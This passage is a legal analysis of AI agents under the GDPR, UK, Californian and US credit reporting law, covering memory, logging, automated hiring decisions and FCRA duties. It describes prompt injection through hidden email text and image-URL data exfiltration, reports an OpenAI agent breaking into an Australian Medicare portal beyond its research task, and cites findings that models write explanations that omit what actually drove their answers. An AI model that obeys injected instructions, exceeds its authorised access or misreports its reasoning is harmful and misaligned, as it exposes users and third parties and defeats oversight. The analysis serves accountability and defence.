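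Mistakes also persist in an agent's memory. The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. If the agent gathered that information from many sources and drew further inferences from it, the company may struggle to find the original error, let alone correct everything that followed from it, though the GDPR's accuracy principle requires it to try.

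Logging an agent's activity creates a conflict within the GDPR. A controller has to demonstrate compliance, which with an agent means recording what it read and did, but those records are themselves personal data. A language model that serves several processes can accumulate logs of personal data from all of them. The AEPD proposes that the shared model record only the source and type of each request, while each process keeps the content under its own retention rules. This seems workable for a large employer that runs its own systems, but harder for a small one renting a finished product.

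The controller normally has one month to answer a request for access or erasure. In a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held that a customer could learn when and why staff had consulted his data, though generally not which employees had done so. By the same reasoning, Ana would be entitled to know on which dates an assistant opened her messages and why. But the supplier must protect the traveller's private correspondence when it replies, and may first have to establish which Ana made the request. The AEPD says controllers have to design both memory and logs from the start so that they can answer such requests.

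### Impact assessments and the rule of 2

The GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk for people. The AEPD thinks that whether using an agent triggers this duty depends on the processing. A controller that adds an agent to a process it has already assessed should still review the assessment. An inbox assistant with many users probably needs an assessment, because the GDPR requires one for large-scale processing of special category data.

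It is less clear what an assessment should contain, because it has to describe the planned processing and an agent plans its own. The AEPD acknowledges that the same input can produce very different sequences of actions, which makes any test done before launch less reliable. It also acknowledges that errors compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, it completes a fifty-step task without a mistake only about 60% of the time. The AEPD therefore recommends continuous automated testing against known correct results, gradual rollout starting with low-risk work, and "circuit breakers" that stop an agent when it does something like opening records in bulk.

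Reed and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the duty to build data protection into a system's design. They argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards cannot be enough, and that the controller must technically restrict what the agent can process. They cite a data protection ruling that deploying an AI system without such restrictions breaches the controller's duty and creates the circumstances for the harm.

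The AEPD's simplest restriction is the "rule of 2", under which an agent should never process unvetted input, have access to sensitive information and act automatically all at once without human supervision. The AEPD's example is an agent that replies to email by itself. Anyone can send it a message, it can open sensitive files, and it can act on what it reads. The rule began in 2021 as a security rule for code in web browsers, and Meta and others have since adapted it for agents.

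The danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read. White text on a white background in an email is enough. The agent summarises the message, mistakes the hidden text for a command, and forwards a file. The traveller's assistant has the same three properties, so under the rule its supplier would have to give one of them up:

| What the supplier gives up | What the assistant may do | What the traveller loses |
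|---|---|---|
| Automatic action | Read new mail and search the whole inbox | Must approve every booking, payment and reply |
| Unvetted input | Use the inbox and card without asking | No reading of new mail or web pages that the supplier cannot vouch for |
| Sensitive data | Read new mail and act on it | No access to old messages, personal data or the card |

Only the first option preserves much of the product. It is hard to apply because the AEPD counts writing to long-term memory as an automatic action. Loading an image can also be one. In one attack the AEPD describes, the agent fetches an image from the attacker's server using a web address that contains the stolen data. A supplier that asks for approval only before payments would miss both actions. If it asks before every action, the traveller will soon approve without reading.

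The AEPD presents the rule as a security minimum. An agent that satisfies it can still read far too much personal data, keep the data too long or use it for the wrong purpose.

### Whether purpose limits and consent can fit open-ended agents

Fenwick, Jurcys and Minssen (2026), in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, argue that consent and purpose limitation become "functionally obsolete" when nobody can determine an agent's intent in advance, and that the distinction between personal and non-personal data collapses once an agent draws on everything around it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* attributes the difficulty to memory: agents are useful because they retain information between tasks, but the more they retain, the weaker its connection to the purpose for which it was collected.

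Other scholars disagree about whether existing privacy laws are adequate for agents. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) contrasts the views of Navaie and Solove. Navaie argues that these laws can handle agents and has built a toolkit for engineers from them. Solove doubts that they will be adequate, since many of them failed to deal with data brokers. The paper also criticises privacy laws for concentrating on collection and neglecting reuse. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, similarly say that classical data governance dealt with collected data and not with what systems later infer, remember or act on. This criticism does not apply to the GDPR, because its definition of processing includes retrieval, alteration, use and disclosure.

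The AEPD's guide, published months before the article by Fenwick and his co-authors, already contains a counterargument to it. According to the guide, new purposes, excess data and unpredictable behaviour result from how someone configured the system and are not inherent in agents. A controller can fix the main steps of a process in code and let the model work out only the details, limit the model to an approved list of tools, and give each process its own memory.

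The AEPD has the stronger argument for a company's agent. The hiring agent does one job, and an employer can say what data that job needs, block everything else and record the result. If the agent cannot function under those limits, the employer should not be using it for hiring. The argument weakens as the job gets broader. Fixing the steps in advance removes much of what people want from a general assistant, so the critics are right that such a product cannot keep both its full range and those limits. Its range probably has to shrink, because the GDPR does not exempt tools that would be less useful if they complied.

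Better design does not solve the separate problem of consent from third parties. Nobody asked Ana for her consent, and a permission screen shown to the traveller cannot obtain it. Her protection has to come from limits on what the supplier may do with her messages, which is where the Irish regulator has started.

### When an agent breaks into someone else's system

An agent can also reach data that nobody gave it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked it to look into public spending on medicine, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which relies on emails and texts released to parliament, puts the intrusion at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the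 United States, the date the prime minister gave, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a way to make the portal's server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that OpenAI later said the agent was an internal model without the safeguards of its public products.

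OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, the team told Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, by emailing a mailbox for security tips from the public. Information Age reported that staff did not see the email for almost 36 hours.

It appears that nobody broke the notification rules in Australia's Privacy Act 1988. The *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (2024), from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, describes the scheme under which organisations covered by the Act must notify people of certain breaches. The duty falls on the organisation that holds the information, which here was Services Australia. It arises when someone gains unauthorised access to personal information, this is likely to cause a person serious harm, and the holder has not managed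 to prevent that harm.

Personal information means information about an identified or reasonably identifiable individual. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had reached aggregated medical statistics but no individual's medical data, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence of access to personal information or credentials. Aggregated figures can sometimes identify people, such as when a table shows one patient in a small town having a rare operation, and system files may contain staff names. Unless investigators find that the agent reached identifying information of this kind, the notification duty never arose. The OAIC appears to have published no statement on the OpenAI incident, but in 2024 it announced preliminary inquiries into MediSecure, an electronic prescription company, soon after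 hearing of the breach there.

Even if the portal had held patient records, the Act would not have required anyone to give notice before September. Services Australia would have owed the notice, but it did not know about the break-in until then. OpenAI knew in August, but the duty would not have applied to it because it did not hold the records its agent broke into. If the agent had copied them, OpenAI would have been subject to the Act's requirement that organisations collect personal information by lawful and fair means, but that provision would not have obliged it to warn anyone.

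The federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data doesn't depend on whether the data is personal information, but it does require a person who intends the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI says that it learned of the intrusion only in August. Coker reports that the prime minister said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence.

Europe divides responsibility in much the same way. Under the GDPR, the controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. In *Comment*, Hall (2026), a British data protection consultant, thinks the Medicare incident might have fallen below the UK's reporting threshold, since it arguably caused no harm or distress. She dislikes the discretion this gives controllers and prefers the US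 health privacy law HIPAA, which requires notice to individuals, the government and the media within 60 days once a breach affects more than 500 people. That rule would leave less room for argument, but it would not have helped here, because aggregated statistics don't count as personal data under the GDPR or as protected health information under HIPAA, so nobody would have counted toward the 500.

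Suppose an attacker uses a hidden instruction to make the traveller's assistant forward a year of email. If the supplier is a controller, it has 72 hours after becoming aware of the breach to notify the regulator. If it is only a processor, it must instead notify the controller, which is the traveller, and the household exemption takes the traveller outside the GDPR. On that reading, nobody has to tell the regulator or the friends whose messages the attacker now has.

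## Testing whether an agent makes an automated decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about people that software makes without human involvement. An employer can therefore break the GDPR by letting a hiring agent reject applicants on its own, even if the employer has a legal basis for every file the agent opens. France adopted a version of this rule in 1978, and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced, also contained one.

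Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Both a one-line spreadsheet rule and a language model can meet these conditions. The controller may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the controller may not base the decision on special category data unless the person has explicitly consented to that or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

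Hiring clearly meets the condition on effects. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example, along with the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an effect is significant if it can change a person's circumstances, last a long time or exclude them from something. Most targeted advertising does not meet this test.

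When the traveller's assistant buys a non-refundable ticket, it binds its owner to pay, which is a legal effect. But because the owner asked for the ticket, a supplier that counts as a controller could normally rely on the contract exception. Article 22 is more useful to the traveller against other people's agents, such as an insurer's agent that refuses a claim for a cancelled trip.

### A ban or a right to object

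Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject to" these decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about what that means. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that it is a right to object, so a controller may automate until somebody objects. The text gives this reading some support. The provision sits in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, and it does not expressly prohibit such decisions, whereas the EU's directive on police data, adopted on the same day, expressly requires member states to prohibit them.

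The regulators' 2018 guidelines treat Article 22 as a ban. This reading better explains the consent exception, because a controller that could automate decisions until someone objected would never need explicit consent. The Court of Justice took the same view in *SCHUFA* (2023), holding that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle and applies without individuals having to invoke it.

An applicant who receives a rejection email usually can't tell whether a person or an AI agent wrote it. A right that depends on objecting would therefore be of little use to applicants who don't know there is anything to object to.

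### When a score is already the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, gave a lender negative information about a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. The applicant asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA disclosed the applicant's score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

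The Court of Justice rejected this. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court of Justice also worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which knew how the score worked, and the lender generally couldn't give one because it didn't know.

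The judgment does not define "strongly". Later in December 2023, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the same reasoning to the public employment service, whose software estimated jobseekers' chances of finding work and sorted them into groups. Counsellors had the final say, but the court held that this did not rule out an automated decision, because the software's estimate could itself be the decision if it largely determined what the counsellors did. The court sent the case back for findings on that point.

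In Europe, a vendor that scores job applicants for many employers may be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR even if it never rejects anyone itself. In the United States, the treatment of the same score depends on the separate definitions in credit reporting law.

### Which of the agent's choices is the decision

SCHUFA produced one number for the lender to use, whereas a hiring agent makes dozens of choices before anyone receives an email. Most of these choices affect nobody by themselves. Suppose 600 people apply for the warehouse manager's job and the employer's agent handles the applications as follows.

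| Step | Result | Is it an Article 22 decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drops applicants whose CVs show no forklift licence | 80 people are out | Yes, for those 80 |
| The agent chooses which websites to search | Nobody is out yet | Probably not, though it may shape what follows |
| The agent buys background files and drops anyone the vendor rates "high risk" | 20 people are out | Yes, and the vendor's rating is probably a decision too |
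| The agent ranks the other 500 and keeps ten | 490 people are out | Yes, for those 490 |
| The recruiter reads ten files, interviews four people and hires one | Nine people are out | No, if she really weighs them up herself |

Whether a person was involved has to be judged separately for each applicant. The recruiter made the decision for ten of the applicants, but the other 590 were rejected before the recruiter saw anything. An employer that describes its process as a whole will tend to get this wrong, because it might say that a person makes the hiring decision when that is true only for the ten.

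A decision can therefore also come early, at a step that seems routine. The licence rule ends the process for 80 people, some of whom may have a licence that the agent failed to find in a badly scanned CV. The choice of websites does not end the process for anyone. If it later causes a low score, it forms part of the resulting decision, and the employer has to be able to account for it there.

The AEPD notes that an agent may carry out only part of a processing operation, with people or other systems doing the rest. This supports examining the whole chain of steps to find where each person's outcome became fixed. The AEPD's guide also treats "other automated actions" separately from Article 22 and lists the side effects of processing among the risks a controller must manage. The controller therefore remains responsible for choices that fall outside Article 22.

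An agent's side effects can harm an applicant more than a rejection would. To confirm an applicant's dates of employment, for example, an agent might email her current manager, who did not know she was looking for another job. She may lose that job even though the agent never decided whether to hire her. In *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice read "decision" broadly enough to include acts that affect a person in many different ways, so she could argue that sending the email was an Article 22 decision. The prospective employer might answer that the email was a routine inquiry and that the manager's reaction was the manager's own decision. Her argument seems the better one where the harm was easy to foresee, but she would have an easier claim under the rules on purpose and legal basis, which don't require her to show a decision.

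### When a person's review counts

Article 22 doesn't apply if a person is meaningfully involved before the decision. The employer then needs no exception and doesn't have to provide the safeguards, so employers have a strong reason to put someone in the process. Under the 2018 guidelines, however, a controller cannot avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely applying the software's output doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

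The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard on 4 April 2023 in cases brought by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software flagged signs of fraud. Uber said its risk staff had reviewed the cases, and the lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court instead concluded that the reviewers' part was not much more than a purely symbolic act, because Uber had not adequately explained their qualifications or how they could influence the result.

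The rulings also show that small decisions can count. The court treated automatically matching drivers to rides and setting fares as decisions that significantly affected drivers, since they determine what a driver earns. It took the same view of Ola's use of a fraud probability score and an earnings profile. Any one ride is trivial, but the same system allocates every ride. An agent that assigns warehouse shifts would also be making decisions that significantly affect workers, even if no single shift mattered much.

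Enforcement has since grown. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalty payments because it had not given drivers the explanations the appeal court had ordered. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, links Article 22 decisions to an €825 million fine on Uber. Breaches of Article 22 can be fined up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For platform workers, a 2024 EU directive goes further by allowing only a human to decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had to put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

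These rules rely on a reviewer with authority and competence to catch mistakes. Two 2025 experiments tested how well people catch mistakes in hiring.

In *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination*, the larger study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a generic system that discriminated by gender, and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Those who had the fair system made less biased choices, though their own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness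 and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen applicants for 16 occupations, over 1,526 scenarios. The applicants were equally qualified, and their names and membership of affinity groups signalled their race. Participants who worked alone, or with an AI that had no racial preference, chose the different groups at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. In some circumstances, the AI's advice influenced even people who thought it was poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand made participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes about the job.

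Neither study reproduces a real hiring process. Participants had no vacancy to fill and no colleague to answer to, and the Wilson study did not use professional recruiters. But real recruiters usually work under more time pressure than people in an experiment, and the agent advising them has often filtered out the evidence they would need to disagree with it. The results give good reason to doubt that an override button makes a recruiter's involvement meaningful.

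A recruiter who spends five minutes reviewing each of the 590 rejected files needs about 49 hours, which is more than a working week and removes most of the reason for having the agent. At ten seconds each, she would finish in under two hours but would not have usefully reviewed any of them. Employers will want something in between, such as properly reviewing borderline cases and a random sample of the rest. That would improve the agent, but an applicant whose file nobody opened has still been subject to a solely automated decision.

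How often reviewers override the agent is weak evidence on its own, since a low rate could mean that the agent is accurate or that the reviewers aren't paying attention. An employer could learn more by adding some files with deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the recruiter corrects. An employer that has never checked whether its reviewers catch errors is exposed to both automation bias and the shifting of all responsibility onto human supervisors, which the AEPD lists among the threats that come with agents.

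### Exceptions, safeguards and explanations

An employer is most likely to use the contract exception. The 2018 guidelines interpret "necessary" narrowly, so a controller cannot rely on the exception if a less intrusive method would work. However, their example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications supports the use of some hiring agents. The guidelines accept that an automated first sift may be necessary if the employer cannot otherwise identify suitable candidates. An employer with 600 applicants has a much weaker case, and one with 40 has almost none.

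Consent is a poor alternative. Regulators doubt that people can freely consent when the other side has much more power, and an applicant who thinks she won't get the job if she refuses has no real choice. An employer could offer human review to anyone who asked, without penalty, but it would need staff to do the reviews. Few national laws authorise automated hiring.

When an employer relies on the contract or consent exception, applicants have the right to obtain human intervention, to give their point of view and to contest the decision. Unlike a recruiter who reviews a file beforehand, the person who intervenes at this stage must reconsider a decision the agent has already made, taking the applicant's arguments into account. Her involvement therefore doesn't take the decision out of Article 22.

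The GDPR entitles people subject to these automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved", so that they can contest the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month on the basis of an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach that result. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not meet this requirement. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might. If the agency claims that part of the explanation is a trade secret, it must give that part to the regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

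Regulators have begun to enforce the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 after it automatically turned down credit card applications from people with good credit records and then failed to explain why.

Unlike a scoring formula, an agent built on a language model has no fixed weights for each factor that a company can look up, and the reasons it gives when asked may be unreliable. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) showed that researchers could push models towards particular answers, for instance by arranging earlier multiple-choice examples so that the right answer was always "(A)". The models then wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. The Court of Justice requires a description of the principles actually applied, which such an explanation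 doesn't provide.

The court's suggestion about different data is more promising. The employer can run the applicant's file again with one fact changed, though it would have to run both versions repeatedly because an agent may act differently each time. Suppose the agent rejects the original file in 14 of 20 runs, but in only 5 of 20 once the employer removes an eighteen-month gap in the work history. The employer can then tell the applicant, with some confidence, that the gap counted against her. If the agent still rejected the changed file in 13 runs, the gap probably made little difference.

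If an agent rejects the same file 14 times out of 20 and accepts it six times, chance played a large part in the outcome. An honest explanation would have to say so, and it is hard to see how an employer could then defend the decision. The employer also needs to be able to repeat the conditions, including the model version and the web pages the agent read. The AEPD lists traceability and ways of making an agent's behaviour repeatable among the measures a controller could adopt.

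### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to amend Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the amended article would list when automated decisions are allowed instead of stating a right not to be subject to them. It would also let a decision count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it.

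EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected to both. It said the proposal turns a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, and gives controllers much more discretion over contracts. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, also criticised the move away from a general ban.

The objection about contracts is the stronger one. A rule that allows automated decisions only in three cases permits the same decisions as a rule that bans them except in those three cases, though losing the word "right" could still affect how courts read the article in doubtful cases. The new contract test would change results immediately. The employer with 40 applicants, who today would struggle to show that it needs an agent to reject them, could no longer fail just because a recruiter had time to read 40 CVs.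 The Commission's only limit on this, in a recital reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), was that a controller with several equally effective automated solutions should use the less intrusive one.

The Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped only half of the Commission's idea in its first draft of 20 February 2026. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 17 April, confirms that the compromise keeps a ban with limited exceptions. But it also says that recital 38 would make clear that a decision can be necessary for a contract even if software is not the only way to take it.

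Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital cannot override its articles. Here the article uses only the word "necessary", which is vague enough for the recital to determine its meaning. If the recital is kept, employers will probably get most of what the Commission offered them.

The Council of the EU's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), again included a right not to be subject to automated decisions, the three exceptions, the safeguards and the limits on special category data. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White highlights the provisions on personal data, AI training, cookies and incident reporting but not Article 22, so that article probably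 changed little after June.

The European Parliament has not yet settled its position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that a joint June draft from two of its committees largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions that an earlier draft proposed. Rudl, in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the two institutions can begin only after that. The EU's leaders had wanted the whole package agreed by the end of 2026. Until a new text takes effect, employers must meet the existing test, including its narrow reading of necessity.

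### Britain and California

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, and requires controllers to consider how far profiling produced the decision. This requirement brings part of the *SCHUFA* reasoning into the statute, since a recruiter who mostly adopts a score will find it harder to claim that she was meaningfully involved.

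The UK GDPR no longer generally bans significant decisions made solely by automated means. An employer may let an agent reject applicants on most of the ordinary legal bases, including its legitimate interests, as long as it tells applicants about the decision and lets them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B still bans such decisions, with exceptions, when they are based even partly on special category data. This could affect hiring agents more often than employers expect, because CVs mention trade union work and disabilities, and an agent that searches the web may find out which church an applicant attends. Article 22D lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could change which decisions count as automated without a new Act.

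California's rules on automated decisions add new restrictions rather than loosen an earlier ban. Its privacy agency made them under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. The Act covers job applicants as well as customers, but generally only if the business has annual revenue above roughly $27 million or handles personal data on a large scale. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, must notify people before using it, explain on request how it reached a decision about them and, in many cases, let them opt out.

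An employer does not have to offer the opt-out if it uses the technology only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the technology works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. It can also avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. So a Californian applicant often cannot stop the agent from assessing her, though she can find out that it did.

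| Rules | May the hiring agent reject people on its own? | What applicants get |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR today | Only under an exception, and the contract exception is narrow | Human intervention, a chance to respond and contest, an explanation |
| Commission's 2025 proposal | Yes, if necessary for a contract, even if a recruiter could have decided | The same |
| Council's 2026 drafts | Probably the same as under the proposal, by way of a recital | The same |
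| UK since February 2026 | Usually, unless the decision uses special category data | Notice, a chance to respond and contest, human intervention |
| California from 2027 | Yes | Advance notice, an explanation, sometimes an opt-out or appeal |

California's rules are more specific than Europe's about what a human reviewer must do. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that substantially facilitated a human decision, but the state's privacy agency dropped that language in 2025 after businesses objected. If a recruiter studies each file and then follows the agent's score nearly every time, her employer may therefore fall outside the Californian rules, although in Europe, after *SCHUFA*, the score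 she relied on could still count as the decision.

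## Testing whether an agent produces a consumer report under US credit reporting law

An employer that avoids California's rules on automated decisions by having a recruiter study every score may still owe duties under the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), because that Act applies however much a person was involved. Its coverage depends on who supplied the information and why. Congress passed it in 1970 to regulate credit bureaus and firms that sold dossiers on people's private lives. According to Kistler and Bhaumik's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2026), the Act's sponsor, Senator William Proxmire, described a company whose files on 45 million people covered drinking and adultery and came largely from conversations with neighbours. That complaint began the main case testing whether the Act covers AI hiring tools.

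### The two definitions

The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines "consumer report" and "consumer reporting agency" in terms of each other, so the parts of each definition are easier to test separately.

A consumer report is a communication of "any information", in writing, speech or another form, so a score on a recruiter's screen is enough. The subjects it can bear on include character, reputation and "personal characteristics", and together they cover almost anything an agent could learn about a job applicant. If a firm collected the information for one of the purposes the Act lists, it counts even if nobody uses it. Employment is one of those purposes and includes promotion, reassignment and staying in a job, so an agent that ranks existing staff before a round of redundancies could produce consumer reports too. The information only has to be one factor in the decision, which is an easier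 test than the one in *SCHUFA*, where the lender had to draw strongly on the score.

The definition of a consumer reporting agency is narrower. Either assembling or evaluating information is enough, so on the text alone a firm that only scores information its customers send could qualify. But the firm must do this regularly and for the purpose of furnishing consumer reports to third parties. Most of the argument is about that purpose and about who does the assembling.

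Two federal appeal courts read the definition narrowly in 2019. In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, a man lost a job with Georgia's public health department after Thomson Reuters's online research service wrongly showed a theft conviction. The appeal court in New York held that the definition covers only firms that specifically intend to supply consumer reports. Thomson Reuters did not, because its contracts barred customers from using the service for hiring. In *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*, a couple could not refinance their home after underwriting software from the mortgage company Fannie Mae wrongly showed an earlier foreclosure. The appeal court for the western states held that the lenders had assembled and evaluated the information, using a tool that Fannie Mae supplied. It added that Fannie Mae's purpose was in any case to buy mortgages from those lenders, not to furnish reports.

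*Kidd* does little to help the vendor of a hiring agent, because the vendor can hardly deny that it expects employers to use the agent for hiring. Applicants face a serious obstacle in *Zabriskie*, which binds federal trial judges in California, where many of these vendors are based.

The FTC has treated web profiles as consumer reports when a firm marketed them for hiring. In 2012 Spokeo, which built profiles of people from online and offline sources, paid $800,000 to settle FTC charges that it had marketed them to recruiters without following the FCRA. The case is the closest precedent for an agent that reads the web, though it is only a settlement. The supplier of a general-purpose consumer assistant has a stronger defence than Spokeo had. If a user asks the assistant to look into a prospective nanny, the user is hiring someone, but the supplier did not set out to sell employment checks.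 A supplier that advertised the assistant for vetting nannies would lose much of that defence.

### Information from a firm's own dealings

A report is not a consumer report if it contains only information about "transactions or experiences between the consumer and the person making the report". Suppose the hiring agent asks a past employer about an applicant, and the employer replies that she ran its night shift well for three years. The reply falls outside the FCRA because the employer is describing its own dealings with her. If the employer adds that an earlier employer had caught her stealing, the exclusion no longer applies.

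Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) lists the exclusion for a company's own dealings with a consumer among the threshold questions for courts considering AI hiring tools. A vendor that scores CVs will have difficulty relying on it, because a CV describes the applicant's dealings with schools and past employers, even if the applicant types it into a form the vendor hosts.

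The exclusion is a much better fit for an agent that tests applicants. In *Hodge v. Texaco* (1992), a federal appeals court held that a laboratory's report of an employee's drug test fell within the exclusion because the laboratory was reporting on its own test. A vendor whose agent quizzes an applicant on warehouse safety and reports that she got 17 of 20 answers right could make the same argument. The vendor could not make that argument if it combined the result with her employment history or online profiles.

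### What the law requires once there is a consumer report

Duties fall on the agency and on the employer that uses the report.

| Stage | Consumer reporting agency | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the report | Get the employer's certification that it will follow the rules and not discriminate unlawfully | Tell the applicant in a separate document that it may obtain a report, and get written authorisation |
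| Preparing the report | Supply it only for a permissible purpose, follow reasonable procedures for "maximum possible accuracy", leave out most adverse items over seven years old | |
| Before a rejection | | Give the applicant a copy of the report and a summary of her rights |
| After a rejection | | Send an adverse action notice naming the agency and explaining her rights to a free copy and to dispute errors |
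| If she disputes the report | Reinvestigate, normally within 30 days, and correct or delete what is wrong | |

Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) explains that the employer has to wait a reasonable time between the two notices. The wait gives the applicant a chance to correct a mistake before she loses the job. An agent that scores an application and sends the rejection a minute later does not give her that chance.

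An agent can also break the earlier rules by itself. Suppose an employer gives its hiring agent an account with a background-check company, and the agent orders a file on an applicant who has not signed an authorisation. The employer has broken the Act before anyone opens the file. Bloomberg Government points out that the duties can apply whether a recruiter, a set of rules or a model makes the decision. This is one of the easier problems to prevent, because the employer can block the order until its system holds a signed form.

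The accuracy and dispute requirements are harder to apply to a score. A vendor can check whether an applicant holds a forklift licence, but it cannot verify in advance a prediction that she will quit within six months. She can dispute what the vendor has recorded about her licence and ask it to run the score again, but it is much less clear how she could dispute the prediction.

A job applicant may not see her score. When a consumer asks an agency for her file, the Act does not require the agency to disclose "credit scores or any other risk scores or predictors", so a vendor could send her the facts it holds and withhold the score that led to her rejection. She is more likely to get the score from the employer, which must give her a copy of the report before rejecting her. If the score is part of the report, the copy should include it.

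The adverse action notice must state that the consumer reporting agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. That was accurate when a credit bureau sent a file to a personnel manager. If the vendor's agent ranks the applicants and sends the rejections itself, the employer may have to send a false statement.

### *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

Eightfold AI sells hiring software to more than 100 employers, including Microsoft, PayPal and Morgan Stanley. In January 2026 two jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued it in a California state court under the FCRA, a similar 1975 California statute and the state's unfair competition law. Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal through a web address that contained Eightfold's name. Bhaumik got an automated rejection from Microsoft two days after she applied.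 Neither got an interview.

The plaintiffs describe how Eightfold produces its "Match Score", drawing mostly on the company's engineering blog. A language model first compares the applicant's history with the job description, so that it can recognise similar jobs with different titles. The system then measures the overlap in skills, how the applicant's seniority fits the post, what her future job titles might be, and how closely she resembles the hiring manager and successful staff. It combines these measures into a score from 0 to 5, in half-point steps, using tens of millions of past applications with known outcomes. Employers see the applicants in ranked order, and the plaintiffs say that often nobody opens the files near the bottom.

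The allegations about outside data matter most for the FCRA. According to the complaint, Eightfold confirms in its privacy policy that it adds information from LinkedIn, GitHub and the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and that it infers a person's attitudes, intelligence and aptitudes. The plaintiffs also allege that it collects social media profiles, location data and records of activity on people's devices. They make that claim about their own applications only "upon information and belief", which means they do not yet have direct evidence.

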